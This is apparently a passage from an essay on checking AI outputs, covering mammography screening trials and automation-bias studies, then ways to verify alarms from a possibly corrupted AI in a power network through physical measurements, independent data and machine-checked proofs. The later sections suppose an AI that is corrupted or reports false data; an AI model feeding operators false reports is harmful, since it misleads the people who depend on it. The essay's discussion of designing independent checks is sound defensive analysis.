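Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group, 29% more than the 262 in the standard group. But screening programmes can also find more cancers by detecting some that would never have caused harm. A stricter test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the final interval cancer results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. According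 to HealthDay (2026), the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cancers compared with 93.

That 12% difference could easily be chance, since a gap at least as large would arise about 40% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The trial is good evidence that replacing most second readers did not make screening much worse. It did not lead to more false alarms either, since radiologists in both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, according to epocrates. The 76 extra cancers are harder to interpret. The AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra ones would probably not have come to light within two years, and nobody yet knows how many would ever have become dangerous.

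The German PRAIM study instead used AI as an additional check, with two radiologists still reading every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection* (Eisemann et al., 2025) covers 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. Each radiologist could choose whether to use the AI, which labelled some mammograms as normal before the radiologist looked. For the mammograms it rated most suspicious, the software raised an alert only if the radiologist called them normal, and then showed where to look again.

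In PRAIM, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and they recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. The software raised 3,959 late alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. The alerts could account for most of the extra cancers found, although the other radiologist would have found some of them anyway. The study was not randomised, so radiologists may have used AI more for certain women, and the published results did not include interval cancers.

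### Who should judge first

Showing people a wrong AI answer first can make them much less accurate. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. About 80% of the ratings were correct when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and 46% among the most experienced. Some of these mistakes would not have changed a patient's treatment, because neighbouring ratings can lead to the same decision.

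In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?*, Bernstein and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists look for signs of lung cancer in chest X-rays, with and without results from a supposed AI whose errors the researchers had chosen in advance. Without AI, the radiologists missed about 3% of the abnormal X-rays. When the AI wrongly called abnormal X-rays normal, the radiologists missed about a third of them. They missed fewer when the researchers told them that the AI's result would not stay in the patient's file, so fear of having to explain a disagreement may be part of the problem.

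Suppose an AI wrongly clears 10 of every 100 abnormal X-rays, and a radiologist who sees its answer first misses a third of those 10. About 3 of the 100 get past both, about as many as the radiologist would miss alone. If the radiologist judges first and misses 3% of the 10, only about 0.3 get past both. Showing the radiologist the AI's answer first could therefore remove the whole benefit of having two checkers. The radiologists' miss rates come from only six people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the effect was large.

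MASAI seems to contradict this, since radiologists had the AI's scores available and screening was no worse. But the software in that Swedish trial was real and mostly right, while the experimenters made theirs wrong unusually often. An accurate AI can help more people than it misleads under normal conditions, though the experiments are a better guide to what happens once the AI is corrupted.

Screening programmes may be able to save work and still keep the human check blinded. Most of MASAI's saving came from dropping the second radiologist, not from showing the AI's answer to the first. A programme could use one reader for most women and hide the AI's score until that reader had recorded a decision, as PRAIM did with its alerts, though MASAI did not test this.

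### Confirmation by another method

Breast screening also has a safeguard that does not depend on reading images. Before treating a woman for cancer, doctors normally take a tissue sample, which a pathologist examines under a microscope. If a radiologist and an AI have both mistaken a harmless shadow for a tumour, the pathologist will usually catch the mistake. Doctors don't take a sample when both have cleared the mammogram, though, so this safeguard protects against unnecessary treatment but not missed cancers.

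A different method helps because it tends to fail in different circumstances, which is also why American officers compared satellites with radars. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers work out what could make every part fail at once and change the design to prevent it, rather than relying on separately produced designs to differ by chance. Operators of the power network could likewise list what would make the AI's alarm false, then choose a check that those causes would not affect.

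A physical measurement is a good check when the worry is false data. If the AI reports that an intruder has switched off a transformer, an engineer can go to the substation and measure the voltage with a hand-held meter, whose reading an intruder in the network cannot alter. Even if this check were only as accurate as the blinded human checker in the earlier example, it would multiply the odds by 18, compared with 1.6 for a second leading model. However, it takes longer, and the engineer may have to drive there.

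A separate data source can be quicker. A neighbouring power company records the electricity that crosses the border between the two networks, and the operators can phone to compare its figures with their own. This works only if the neighbour uses its own meters, because figures that both companies copy from one shared database will agree even when the database is wrong. A second AI is also more useful if it reads the neighbour's data instead of the first AI's, although the two models could still make the same mistake in reasoning.

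A machine-checked proof removes almost all doubt about the reasoning. Someone writes the claim and its proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker tests whether every step follows from the ones before. The program rejects an invalid step whether a person, an honest AI or a corrupted AI wrote it. The core of a proof checker can be small enough for experts to inspect line by line, which nobody can do with a large AI model.

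A valid proof can still lead to a bad decision if its assumptions are wrong. Given a map of the network, an AI could prove that opening six switches will isolate a substation. If the map omitted a cable, the proof would still be valid, but the substation might stay connected. The proof also could not show that there was an intruder to justify isolating it. People must also check that the formal claim means what they think it means. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment might have proved a faulty program correct by using a definition of a straight line that left out one of the two angles.

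Some conclusions can't be checked this way. A meter can show that a voltage reading is false, but not whether an intruder or a broken sensor caused it, or what an intruder would do next. Someone still has to judge those questions, possibly before the engineer reaches the substation.
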